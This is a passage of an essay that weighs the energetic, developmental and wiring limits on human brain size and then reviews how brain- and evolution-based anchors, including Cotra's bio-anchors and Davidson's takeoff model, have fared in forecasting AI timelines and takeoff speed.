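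Some of the energy for a larger brain may also have come from other parts of the body. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that a richer diet allowed human ancestors to have a smaller gut, leaving more energy for the brain. When Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species in 2011, they found no such trade-off with the gut, though species with larger brains tended to have less fat. In *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* (2024), Bezerra, Helle and colleagues scanned the brains and organs of 70 young women to look for trade-offs in living people. Women with larger brains seemed to have less muscle and organ tissue and less fat, but both estimates were so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

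Cooking may have helped our ancestors feed larger brains, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* contrasts people with gorillas, which eat for about eight hours a day and have about 30 billion neurons. But those neurons need only about 180 kilocalories a day, so most of a gorilla's eating supports the rest of its body. Evidence of fire is patchy before about 400,000 years ago, by which time much of the growth in human brains had already happened. Researchers have measured the brain's energy use well, but they still don't know how our ancestors got that energy.

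### Birth and childhood

The best-known explanation for a limit on head size is childbirth. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued that upright walking had narrowed the pelvis while brains were growing, so mothers had to give birth earlier in the baby's development. Obstructed labour killed many mothers and babies before modern surgery.

In 2012, however, Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued that pregnancy ends when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can supply. They estimated that a pelvis about three centimetres wider would be enough to deliver a baby as developed as a newborn chimpanzee. Anna Warrener and colleagues later measured people walking and running, and found that wider hips did not make either more tiring. A wide pelvis may have other drawbacks, such as weaker support for the organs above it, so the dispute continues.

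Patel suggested that if human brains were twice as large, the mother or the baby would die without a caesarean. This assumes that the newborn's head would also double in size. A newborn's brain is less than 30 percent of its adult size, so a larger adult brain could come from faster or longer growth after birth. Birth therefore makes a large brain harder to develop, but it doesn't set a maximum size. The extra growth after birth would increase the brain's energy use during childhood, when it is already highest.

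A long childhood is also dangerous. Shulman imagines a small mammal or lizard with a 50 percent chance of dying every few months, and considers extending its learning period from 3 months to 30. If the 50 percent applies to every three months, half of the young survive to 3 months and one in 1,024 (2^10) survives to 30 months. Shulman says the extension cuts the number of survivors by a factor of 1,024, but the factor is 512 (2^9), because half of the young would have died in the first three months anyway.

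The correction doesn't affect his point. If the animal learned ten times as much in ten times as long, and each survivor therefore had ten times as many young, the total number of young would still fall to 10/512 of what it was, or about 2 percent.

We can work out the best length of childhood under the same assumptions. If a fraction *m* of the young die per unit of time, and the benefit of learning is proportional to the time *t* spent on it, selection favours the *t* that maximises

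*t* × e^(−*mt*)

which is *t* = 1/*m*. For Shulman's animal that is a little over four months. Among hunter-gatherers, about 60 percent of children live to 15, which means an average death rate of 3.4 percent a year, and 1/*m* is about 29 years. The real optimum is shorter because learning has diminishing returns, but low death rates clearly make a long childhood affordable.

For humans, a still longer childhood may reduce the number of offspring more by shortening the time for having children than by increasing deaths before adulthood. At a death rate of 1 percent a year, only about 5 percent of young people would die during a five-year delay in adulthood. But a woman who would have had children from 19 to 39 would lose a quarter of her fertile years. A larger brain that needed five more years to learn would have to bring a considerable benefit to make up for the delay.

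### Disease, famine and harmful mutations

A larger brain uses energy that the body could otherwise spend on fighting infections or surviving a famine. If doubling the brain raised a person's energy needs by a fifth, fat reserves that would have lasted 60 days would last 50. Shulman argues that for most of history, saving this energy mattered more than a slight gain in planning or problem-solving, because so many people died of hunger and disease. He gives no measurements of how many lives a slightly smaller brain would save.

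Ancient DNA gives some support for the importance of disease. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. The variants with the clearest signs of selection explained 5.7 times as much of the inherited variation in blood and immune traits as random variants would. For mental and nervous traits, they explained no more than random variants would.

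Selection may still have acted on the brain. Thousands of genetic variants affect mental traits, most of them very slightly, so selection on any one of them is hard to detect. Selection on immune traits also intensified in the Bronze Age, perhaps because people lived in larger groups and closer to animals. Disease may have mattered less to the scattered hunter-gatherers among whom brains stopped growing.

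Harmful mutations are a different sort of burden, because they make a brain worse without making it smaller. New ones appear in every generation, and selection removes them faster the more they reduce their carriers' surviving offspring. If a gene mutates at rate *u* per generation and the damaged version reduces carriers' surviving offspring by a fraction *s*, that version settles at a frequency of about *u*/*s*.

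Suppose *u* is 1 in 100,000. Damage that weakens resistance to malaria and reduces the number of offspring by 1 percent would settle at a frequency of 1 in 1,000. Damage that slightly impairs reasoning and reduces the number of offspring by 0.1 percent would settle at 1 in 100. A population therefore carries more of the damage that impairs reasoning when intelligence matters less for survival.

Geneticists understand this process well, but they don't know how much it lowers average human intelligence. In a written discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman suggested that schizophrenia results partly from such mutations, since many genes can contribute to it and selection works against the variants that raise the risk. If the damage to intelligence is substantial, a person without it would be more intelligent than almost anyone alive, with a brain of ordinary size and design. Mutation load is therefore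 a reason to think that the average person is less intelligent than a human brain allows.

### What a doubled brain might gain

Shulman also estimates how much ability our ancestors would have gained from brains twice as large. He takes doubling the brain as an increase of about eight standard deviations in size. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured ability at about 0.25, so this increase predicts a gain of 8 × 0.25 = 2 standard deviations in ability, or 30 IQ points. He thinks this would have been worth too little to our ancestors to justify the extra food.

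Shulman puts a doubling of brain size at eight standard deviations, but he also gives the standard deviation as 10 percent of average brain size, which would make a doubling ten standard deviations. A collection of modern skulls in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) has an average volume of 1,304 millilitres and a standard deviation of 154, or about 12 percent. With those figures, a doubling is 8.5 standard deviations, close to Shulman's eight.

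The correlation is a more serious problem, because it describes small differences between people with the same kind of brain. Hardly anyone has a brain even 40 percent larger than average, so the relationship could flatten or steepen long before brain size doubled. Childhood nutrition may make the correlation too high as an estimate of the effect of size itself, and testing errors make it too low. In the earlier discussion, Shulman put the correlation at 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for testing errors.

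People's brains also differ in size for reasons that have little to do with thinking, such as height. If evolution doubled the brain over many generations, it could adjust the wiring to use the extra neurons. We can test the method on a smaller brain. A chimpanzee's brain is about 900 millilitres smaller than the average in that collection, or 5.8 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.25, this predicts an IQ of about 78. Many people with that score hold jobs and raise families, and all but a few speak fluently, so the prediction is far too high for a chimpanzee. Either size has a much larger effect across large differences than within one species, or most of the difference comes from something other than size. In both cases, the correlation among living people is a poor guide to what another doubling would do.

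Even a rise of two standard deviations in average intelligence could matter enormously to a civilisation. About one person in 30,000 is now at least four standard deviations above average. If the average rose by two, about one in 44 would reach that same level, roughly 700 times as many. But a hunter-gatherer band of 50 people might gain very little from having one such person. Natural selection might therefore not have favoured an increase in intelligence that would have transformed science.

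The same evidence suggests that size isn't the main way to improve a brain. Shulman cites a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and ability, which means the two share only about 6 percent of their genetic variation. The rest of the genetic variation in ability may involve harmful mutations, curiosity, attention and the length of childhood. Even if brains could not have grown, selection could still have made people more intelligent in many other ways.

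### Neurons and wiring

How much a larger brain can do also depends on how many neurons it holds. Herculano-Houzel found that brain mass rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in the rodents she measured, but to the power of about 1.1 in primates. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent brain would be about 40 times heavier, and a primate brain only about 13 times heavier.

Primates fit more neurons into a brain of a given size because most of their neurons stay small. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's 76, yet the monkey has more than three times as many neurons in its cortex. A primate brain twice as large would have about 88 percent more neurons. Nothing in this rule suggests that humans are near its limit, although it only summarises existing species and might fail for a primate with a brain twice the size of ours.

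Elephants and whales show that much larger brains are possible. An elephant's brain weighs about two and a half times as much as a human's, but 98 percent of its neurons are in the cerebellum, perhaps because a trunk is so difficult to control. Its cortex is twice as heavy as ours but has a third as many neurons. Blue whales have far larger brains than humans but roughly as many neurons, though the figures for whales are less certain than those for elephants.

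Energy can't explain why elephants have so few neurons in the cortex. An elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person. If energy use rises as body mass to the power ¾, an elephant uses about 16 times as much energy, and a human brain would take little more than 1 percent of the elephant's total. Shulman suggests that elephants and whales would gain less from greater intelligence because they have no hands, or because they live by grazing or straining small animals from the sea. In people, he says, measured intelligence correlates with job success at 0.6 or more for scientists but at about 0.2 for simple manual work, and he imagines a correlation of 0.05 or 0.1 for an elephant. Those last two numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why a brain that needs little of an animal's energy still won't evolve if the animal would gain little from the added intelligence.

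Doubling a brain's volume also makes it about 26 percent longer, so signals take about 26 percent longer to cross it unless they travel faster. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* notes that larger animals compensate with thicker nerve fibres and more insulation around them, which leaves fewer neurons per gram of brain.

When a brain doubles in volume, its long fibres become about 26 percent longer. Signal speed in an insulated fibre is roughly proportional to the fibre's thickness, so to keep the delay constant, each long fibre must also be 26 percent thicker. It then takes up 1.26³, or twice, the volume. If the number of long fibres also doubles, they need four times the space in a brain that has only doubled. A larger brain would therefore probably have fewer long connections per neuron, slower ones, or both. The added delay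 is not large, and elephants evidently cope with it, so it looks like a reason for diminishing returns rather than for a limit at the human size.

### How brains and bodies evolve together

A larger body makes a brain easier to support, because large animals use less energy per kilogram. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) tested whether primates therefore evolved larger bodies before larger brains. He compared 25 pairs of primates and found that species that had separated recently tended to differ more in body size than in brain size. In pairs that had separated earlier, brains had caught up, and in many monkeys and apes they had grown past the size expected for the body. Species with these larger brains tended to live in larger groups and eat more fruit. Early hominins fit the same pattern, but brains grew much faster once *Homo*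 appeared about 2.5 million years ago.

This supports the idea that brains grow when food allows it and group life makes them useful. But the evidence is fairly thin. An earlier study of the same animals had found no delay, and Dunbar's result depends on newer dates for when the species separated. Even with those dates, time explains only about 20 percent of the variation until he sorts the pairs into clusters. His analysis of cause and effect also puts larger groups first, then larger brains and then larger bodies, which is hard to reconcile with bodies growing first.

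*The bigger the animal, the bigger its brain?* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024) describes a comparison of mammals in which brain size levels off once bodies pass a certain size. The brain's share of the energy budget is smallest in the largest mammals, so something other than energy must explain the leveling off, such as wiring problems or a lack of further benefit.

Selection may never have favoured large human brains for their own sake. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a model in which a female divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn skills that bring in more energy. The model reproduces many features of how brains and bodies grew in six hominin species, but in it the larger brain evolves as a by-product of selection for fertility, because the same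 developmental changes affect both.

This conclusion follows partly from the assumptions. In the model, survival is constant and fertility depends only on reproductive tissue, so selection can't act directly on the brain. If the model is roughly right, though, brains could have stopped growing without reaching the best size. Evolution can only follow the paths that development allows, and it stops at the best point on those paths, even if a larger brain off them would be better.

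A lack of variation probably didn't stop human brains from growing further. Gingerich estimates that average brain size in the human line typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, mostly back and forth. At that rate, if every change had been an increase, brains would have doubled in size in about 57 generations.

### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Selection on mental traits seems to have continued after brains stopped growing. Akbari and colleagues tested whether genetic variants became steadily more or less common over time, after accounting for migration and relatedness. They also tracked polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants on a trait. The score that predicts results on intelligence tests today rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores for years of schooling and household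 income also rose. Nearly all of the change came before about 2,000 years ago. The score for brain volume showed no trend.

A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score corresponds to a smaller rise in intelligence. If the score correlates with test results at 0.25, for example, the corresponding rise is about 0.19 standard deviations, or 3 IQ points. The full genetic change could be larger, because the score misses many relevant variants. It could also be smaller, or involve some trait other than intelligence, if the variants had different effects in ancient farmers.

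Scores like these have misled geneticists before. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* shows how, using a simulated trait with no genetic basis. If northern and southern Europeans differ in the trait because of their surroundings, any variant more common in the north will seem to affect it. Adding up thousands of such variants makes it look as if there is a large genetic difference in the trait when there is none.

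To address this problem, Akbari and colleagues repeated the schooling analysis with effects measured in East Asians, whose population history is different, and again found a rise. They also used comparisons within families, which regional differences can't bias, and found weaker evidence in the same direction. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks considers the results consistent with earlier research on recent selection, some of which he traces back to the early 2000s in *How human evolution has been speeding up*.

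What selection was favouring is much less clear. Nobody went to school 8,000 years ago, and Henrich pointed out in his interview with Patel that people can do well at school because they can sit still for a long time. The variants that raise the scores for schooling and intelligence also tend to lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism. The direction of selection can also change, as it did in Iceland, where selection lowered the score for schooling over the last century. The study therefore makes it unlikely that selection on brain-related genes had ended, but it doesn't establish that people became more intelligent.

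The fossils from this period are just as disputed. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues claimed that brains shrank about 3,000 years ago, but UNLV, Villmoare's university, says that only 23 of their 987 skulls came from the critical period and more than half came from the last 100 years. *Human brains have shrunk*, the team's reply, used more skulls and a simpler test. It compared 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls older than 11,700 years, which averaged 1,458 millilitres, with modern skulls, which averaged 1,304. It also listed many earlier studies, from several continents, that had found a decline.

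The simpler test is better evidence that brains shrank than that the shrinking happened 3,000 years ago. It could still exaggerate the decline if large, thick skulls are more likely to survive as fossils. Bodies shrank too, and Stringer thinks this very likely explains some of the change in brains (*Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*). The ancient DNA fits that explanation fairly well, because a decline due to diet or body size wouldn't necessarily change the genetic score for brain volume. But the score predicts brain volume poorly, so it could easily miss a genetic change.

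If brains did shrink, the present average can't be the largest that human bodies can support, because people who hunted and gathered their food and gave birth without surgery had brains about 12 percent larger than ours.

### Which costs apply to machines

Birth, infection and predators limit only living bodies. Mutation has at most a weak counterpart in AI, because developers can copy a trained model exactly and go back to an earlier version if a change makes it worse. Childhood has a closer counterpart in training, but Shulman points out that an animal's chance of surviving falls exponentially as it spends longer learning, while the cost of training an AI system rises roughly in proportion to the computing power it uses.

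Machines currently need far more energy than brains do. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Suppose an AI system that could do a person's job needed 10 kilowatts, or 500 times as much. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost a dollar an hour, less than almost any skilled worker earns. Energy can limit how many such systems run and how quickly developers build larger ones, because power stations and grid connections take years to build. But the cost of electricity rises smoothly with the amount of computing, and there is no reason for it to become prohibitive just above the human level.

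Machines also have communication delays, but their signals travel much faster. A signal at 10 metres per second, a typical speed for many of the brain's long fibres, takes about 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres. Light in a glass fibre crosses a 200-metre building in a millionth of a second. Switches between the chips add more delay, and even a millionth of a second is long enough for a chip to carry out a thousand steps. Engineers therefore have to arrange the work so that chips spend little time waiting for each other. Delay makes very large systems less efficient, but a machine could be many thousands of times larger than a brain before its signals took 15 milliseconds to cross it.

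Training data is probably the tightest of the three constraints. Cannell argued that human brains stopped growing because one lifetime offers too little to learn from, and Shulman similarly says that by AI standards a brain of human size would need many millions of years of education. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by age 13. Shulman said in 2023 that developers were already nearing the end of what the internet could supply.

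Data is also the only one of these constraints obviously connected to the human level, because people wrote most of the text and it contains what people know. A system that only imitated it might have trouble going far beyond the best of the people who wrote it. Developers can avoid this where a computer can check the results. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, started from human games, but its successor AlphaZero learned entirely by playing itself, so its opponent always matched its own strength. In programming, a system can write its own exercises and run tests on its answers.

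Feedback comes much more slowly in other subjects. A more intelligent system couldn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, and a company learns whether a strategy worked only after trying it. In those subjects, a shortage of data could slow AI down near the human level or well above it, depending on how much a better thinker can learn from existing evidence.

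## Brains and evolution as yardsticks in AI forecasts

Most of the constraints that may have stopped brains from growing don't apply to machines, so forecasters have used brains to estimate when AI will reach human level rather than to find a ceiling on it. They estimate how much computing a machine would need to match a brain, then work out when developers could afford it. A forecast can be right about either that date or how fast AI improves afterward and still be badly wrong about the other.

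### A ladder of species

In 2018 Paul Christiano suggested comparing AI with what evolution achieved with brains of different sizes. His ladder runs from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans, and he thought each rung took roughly ten times as much computing as the one below. Lizards are two rungs above insects and humans are only one above primates, even though the difference between insects and lizards seems smaller to us.

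Neuron counts fit the ladder fairly well. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a human 86 billion, so each of the six steps multiplies the count by an average of 6.6. A rat has about 200 million and a raven about 2 billion. But chimpanzees have about a third as many neurons as humans, which puts them only half a step below us.

Christiano compared AI with animals to illustrate how fast it might improve. In his example, which he admitted was not very accurate, AI learns about as well as a crow one year and takes over science from humans the next. He still called this a slow takeoff, because crow-level AI would already be changing the economy. He didn't treat the step from animal to human intelligence as special, since he thought human achievements looked sudden only because evolution had not been selecting for them.

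He also doubted that AI would need as much computing as a human brain to matter. A program can beat every human at chess with far less computing than an insect's brain does, and a brain designed for science might outdo ours at a tenth of the size, roughly that of a monkey's brain, or perhaps a thousandth, roughly that of a rat's. Comparing AI's computing with that of animal brains is therefore a poor guide to when AI will matter.

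AI abilities have not arrived in the order the ladder suggests either. Christiano expected flexible robots in factories and warehouses, probably before AI reached the level of a crow. Instead, language models were writing essays and code by 2023, when robots still moved much less skilfully than crows. We can't place a system on a single rung if it is near the top at one task and near the bottom at another.

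### Cotra's biological anchors

The most detailed forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy in 2020. She asked when a developer could afford to train one model whose copies would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that earlier forecasters had asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would be cheap, but had mostly ignored the cost of finding a program to run on it.

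Her central estimate for the brain is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. This assumes that each synapse fires about once a second, that each firing counts as one to ten operations, and that processes inside the neurons don't require much more computation. She then assumed that the model would need ten times as much computation per second as the brain, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's, as with cameras and eyes, though the model would not need every human ability.

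Cotra had six ways of turning this into the cost of training, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives these central estimates and the weight she put on each:

| Anchor | What it counts | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Training a model of about brain size, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
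| Medium-horizon network | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that every anchor was much too low. The lifetime figure includes a large upward adjustment, because a billion seconds at 10^15 operations per second comes to only 10^24 operations, and developers had already trained systems with nearly that much computing without transforming the economy.

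The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a single search for a brain. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time, and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm. The search lasted 1.2 billion years, or about 4 × 10^16 seconds. A total of 10^41 operations over that time works out to about 2,600 per second for each animal.

By this count, the step from ape to human took very little computation. It occupied the last half percent of the time, and developers whose computing grows 3.6-fold a year add half a percent in a day or two. This doesn't justify forecasting a two-day takeoff, because the anchor counts all the computation evolution used, including in worms whose lineages didn't lead to humans. But it does show that a total for the whole of evolution doesn't measure how hard the last step was.

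10^41 FLOP is not quite a safe upper limit on the computation needed for human-level AI, though some people treat it as one. Because of the observation selection effect, we can't rule out that evolution was lucky and would usually need far more. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum post, objects that anyone who reran evolution would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings. A commenter replied that this hardly matters, since developers will never get anywhere near the evolution anchor. I think the commenter is right that the objection hardly changes the forecast date, but the reply also concedes that the anchor has little effect on the forecast.

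The other anchors are not much more informative about the gap. Basing the network estimates on a brain a third the size of ours would lower them by about a factor of ten, but Cotra's full range covers 22 powers of ten. Even if her method is sound, it is too imprecise to distinguish the computing needed to match a chimpanzee from that needed to match a person.

### Why the forecast was late

To get dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years, and that spending would rise up to a limit. The result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the specific numbers were "very much in flux".

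By 2026 most forecasters expected human-level AI well before 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of Cotra's error to algorithms, using a 2025 assessment by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. She had based that estimate mainly on a study of image classifiers, and had said she spent less time on it than on any other part of the model.

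Forecasters combine the amount of computing and the efficiency of algorithms into one measure, "effective compute". Cotra's assumptions implied that it grows about 3.6-fold a year, and Crox's figure is 10.7-fold. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly 10^23 operations. If training human-level AI needs 10^35, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10^12. That would take about 22 years at Cotra's rate and about 12 years, or until 2032, at Crox's.

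The biological part of the model made surprisingly little difference to its estimates. According to Astral Codex Ten, they barely change if we keep only the anchor based on a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days. But this doesn't show that the anchors were accurate, because the highest and lowest may have cancelled each other out.

Some evidence suggests that the network anchors were too high. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, the largest models of 2026 would have had about 5 × 10^29 operations, around 200 times less than the short-horizon anchor. Yet by then AI could do some tasks that take a person most of a day, which fall in the medium-horizon range. This suggests that a model can learn long tasks without waiting until the end of each one for feedback. It doesn't refute Cotra's estimate, because these models are not transformative in her sense.

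### Davidson's model of takeoff

In January 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's work to ask how fast AI would improve once it could help with AI research. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the length of takeoff in his model depends heavily on the gap between the effective compute needed for the first kind of AI and that needed for the second.

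Davidson used biology in two places. He took Cotra's estimate of about 10^35 operations for human-level AI, and he used human brains as one clue to how much more computation AI would need to do 100 percent of jobs than to do 20 percent. If less able people could do 20 percent of jobs, the gap might be small, because their brain size and neuron number differ from those of more able people by much less than a factor of ten. But this evidence is weak, because AI could already do some things that such people can't, like writing coherent essays. Other evidence pointed to a larger gap, and Davidson settled on a range from 10 to a billion times, with about 10,000 most likely.

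A step like the one from chimpanzee to human would be near the bottom of that range. At the 10.7-fold annual rate, effective compute grows tenfold in less than a year and 10,000-fold in just under four years, even if AI does nothing to speed up research. Much of the disagreement about takeoff could therefore come from whether people estimate the size of the gap from the ape comparison or from something else.

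Davidson's median estimate was about three years to go from 20 to 100 percent, then one to twelve months from human-level AI to superintelligence. The second estimate depends little on biology. In one example, a company trains a human-level AI with 10^32 operations over four months, then uses a tenth of those computers to run copies. If each copy needs 10^16 operations per second, the company can run 100 million. Doubling the efficiency of AI software might take four million researcher-years by then, which 100 million copies could do in two weeks without delays, though Davidson allowed about a month.

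The calculation assumes that the work divides well among many researchers and that they don't spend most of their time waiting for chips or training runs. Davidson's model includes both problems, and no explosion occurs in it if either is severe enough. We know much less about these bottlenecks than about ape brain size, but they matter more to how fast AI would improve beyond human level.

Davidson also considered the jump from chimpanzees to humans directly. He imagined evolution selecting for speed, producing cheetahs and falcons, and then happening to produce humans, who build rockets. That would look like a breakthrough even though evolution had been selecting for speed throughout. He judged the argument two to three times as likely to hold if some new technique could suddenly improve AI by several powers of ten. Someone who gave such a technique a 10 percent chance should therefore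 raise it to between 18 and 25 percent. Davidson called this a small update and left sudden breakthroughs out of his model, so his three-year estimate isn't evidence against them.

His median forecast of 2043 now looks late. He expected investors to recognize AI's potential around 2034, but spending surged within a year or two of the report. Crox found that the same model predicts human-level AI in 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's growth rates.

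### Sutskever's plot

In a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that developers were running out of internet text, and that simply training larger models on more of it would come to an end. He then showed a plot of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic axes. Most mammals fall along one line, and non-hominin primates along another with a similar slope, but hominins follow a much steeper one. Sutskever took this as a precedent in which biology had found a new way to scale.

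The steeper slope is easy to reproduce. Across mammals, brain mass rises roughly as body mass to the power ¾. From *Australopithecus* to modern humans, brain mass tripled while body mass rose from perhaps 37 to 62 kilograms, which gives a power of about 2.1 (ln 3/ln(62/37)).

But neither axis of the plot measures intelligence. The slope shows that hominin brains grew out of proportion to hominin bodies, a comparison that doesn't apply to AI systems because they have no bodies. If Suzana Herculano-Houzel is right that the human brain has the number of neurons expected for a primate brain of its size, hominins evolved a way to feed and use larger brains rather than a new way to build them. The plot reasonably illustrates that an old trend need not be the only one possible, and Sutskever did not claim much more for it. It can't be used to estimate when AI will reach human level or how fast it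 will progress afterward.

### Tripling a model

How long would it take AI developers to repeat the increase in brain size from chimpanzee to human? Suppose neurons correspond to a model's parameters. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its training data, so tripling both takes about nine times as much computing.

Epoch AI's data, as Crox used them, put growth in the computing behind the largest training runs at 3.6-fold a year, before counting better algorithms. The time for a ninefold increase is

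12 × ln 9/ln 3.6 ≈ 21 months

Epoch AI has also published estimates of four- to fivefold growth a year, which would give 16 to 19 months. Other assumptions change the answer more:

| What grows | Increase needed | Yearly growth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data both triple | 9 times | 3.6-fold | 21 months |
| Only parameters triple | 3 times | 3.6-fold | 10 months |
| Both triple, counting better algorithms | 9 times | 10.7-fold | 11 months |

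The human lineage was probably between the first two rows. People take perhaps one and a half times as long as chimpanzees to grow up, so they have more experience to learn from, but not three times as much. That would make the increase 4.5-fold, or 14 months.

All these figures depend on the assumption that tripling a model's size adds as much ability as tripling the brain's size did in human evolution. Without that assumption, 21 months is only the time developers need to buy nine times as much computing. If better wiring or accumulated knowledge produced most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, tripling a model's size might add far less ability.

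The growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and experience since 2020 both make the assumption hard to accept in this simple form. At 3.6-fold a year, training runs would have gone through three and a half ninefold increases in six years, and no single ninefold increase produced anything like the difference between an ape and a person. If extra size helps that much only once something else is in place, the calculation can't be used to predict when that will happen.

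### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with several generations of forecasters, Yudkowsky argues that forecasts like these can't work, whichever biological quantity they start from. One of those forecasters, the roboticist Hans Moravec, estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, almost exactly when he expected, but human-level AI did not follow.

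Yudkowsky argues that the computing needed to build a mind depends on how much people know about building one. Nobody can plot that knowledge over time, or say how much computing a given amount of it would save. A human brain runs on 20 watts, but we wouldn't expect human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computing just as differently, and that comparing them by computing seems better than comparing them by energy only because we understand that difference less.

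Yudkowsky also thinks such forecasts usually predict too late a date. People rarely forget how to do things, so the amount of computing needed to build a mind with the most efficient known method will fall, and these forecasts rely on today's amount. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky found her rate of improvement absurdly slow. It implied that researchers with 2006 methods could have matched 2016's AlphaGo using only 8 to 16 times as much computing. Threefold progress a year would make that factor about 59,000 over the ten years, which is much easier to believe.

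Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's estimate works as a soft upper bound on the date of human-level AI. He argued that once somebody can afford to build it by brute force, they will either do so or find a cheaper way, so new methods would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had already objected in the dialogue that brute force might not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would level off at about the abilities people then imagined GPT-4 would have.

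Karnofsky also defended the earlier forecasts. Yudkowsky had cited a joking law, named after the writer Charles Platt, that human-level AI is always thirty years away, and Cotra's median was about thirty years after her report. But Karnofsky argued that most people in 1988 would have dismissed the whole subject, and that Moravec was not far wrong by comparison.

So far the evidence has supported Cotra's method more than Yudkowsky's reasons for rejecting it. Effective compute has turned out to be a useful measure, and scaling has carried AI well past GPT-4, though with help from new kinds of training. Astral Codex Ten finds no change of approach since 2020 large enough to break the trends. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. A good reply to the comparison with 20 watts is that researchers had measured how performance improves with training compute, but had no such relationship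 for power supply. That supports using compute as a yardstick, but it doesn't show that we can use the brain to estimate how much compute is enough.

His objection also applies to using the 21-month calculation to argue for a steep rise. If brains and AI systems use computing so differently that we can't use the brain to predict when AI will reach human level, then we also can't use the step from ape to human to predict how much a ninefold increase in computing would improve AI.

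### From brains to measured trends

Cotra chose biology partly because she saw no good way to measure AI progress directly. Someone counting automated jobs in 2021 might have said that AI was 0.1 percent of the way to human level and would take a thousand years to get there. Someone else might have said that AI had already mastered vision, hearing and language, and only had to combine them. She told Filan that biological anchors at least replaced this endless argument with something a little more measurable.

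Forecasters now have a better measure than brains or evolution. In March 2025 METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster more recently. METR measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person. The AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* became the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff, based its timelines largely on this kind of evidence. It based the speed of takeoff on an estimate of how much AI would accelerate AI research, and neither calculation used the step from ape to human.

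The leading forecasts of 2025 and 2026 mostly start from what AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing, but biological estimates still have some influence. Crox's date of 2030 depends on Davidson's model, which in turn depends on Cotra's estimate of what it takes to match a brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has said that he once went through Cotra's spreadsheet and changed the numbers to ones he found more plausible.

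The newer method also has a weakness, because forecasters must decide what task length is long enough. The AI Futures Project guessed that AI would begin to improve itself seriously once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. Going from one working day to four working weeks is a twentyfold increase, or a little over four doublings. That would take about 30 months at seven months per doubling, or 17 months at four. A forecaster who thought AI needed to handle two-year projects would add almost five more doublings.

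## How quickly AI has crossed the human range

At a growing number of tasks, AI has gone from worse than a weak human player or student to better than the best. This progress tests theories about the gap more directly than skulls or neuron counts. If all minds face a ceiling near human level, AI should slow down as it nears the best people and stop soon after passing them. If intelligence rises steeply near human level, AI should go from weak to best human performance very quickly.

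### Games and images

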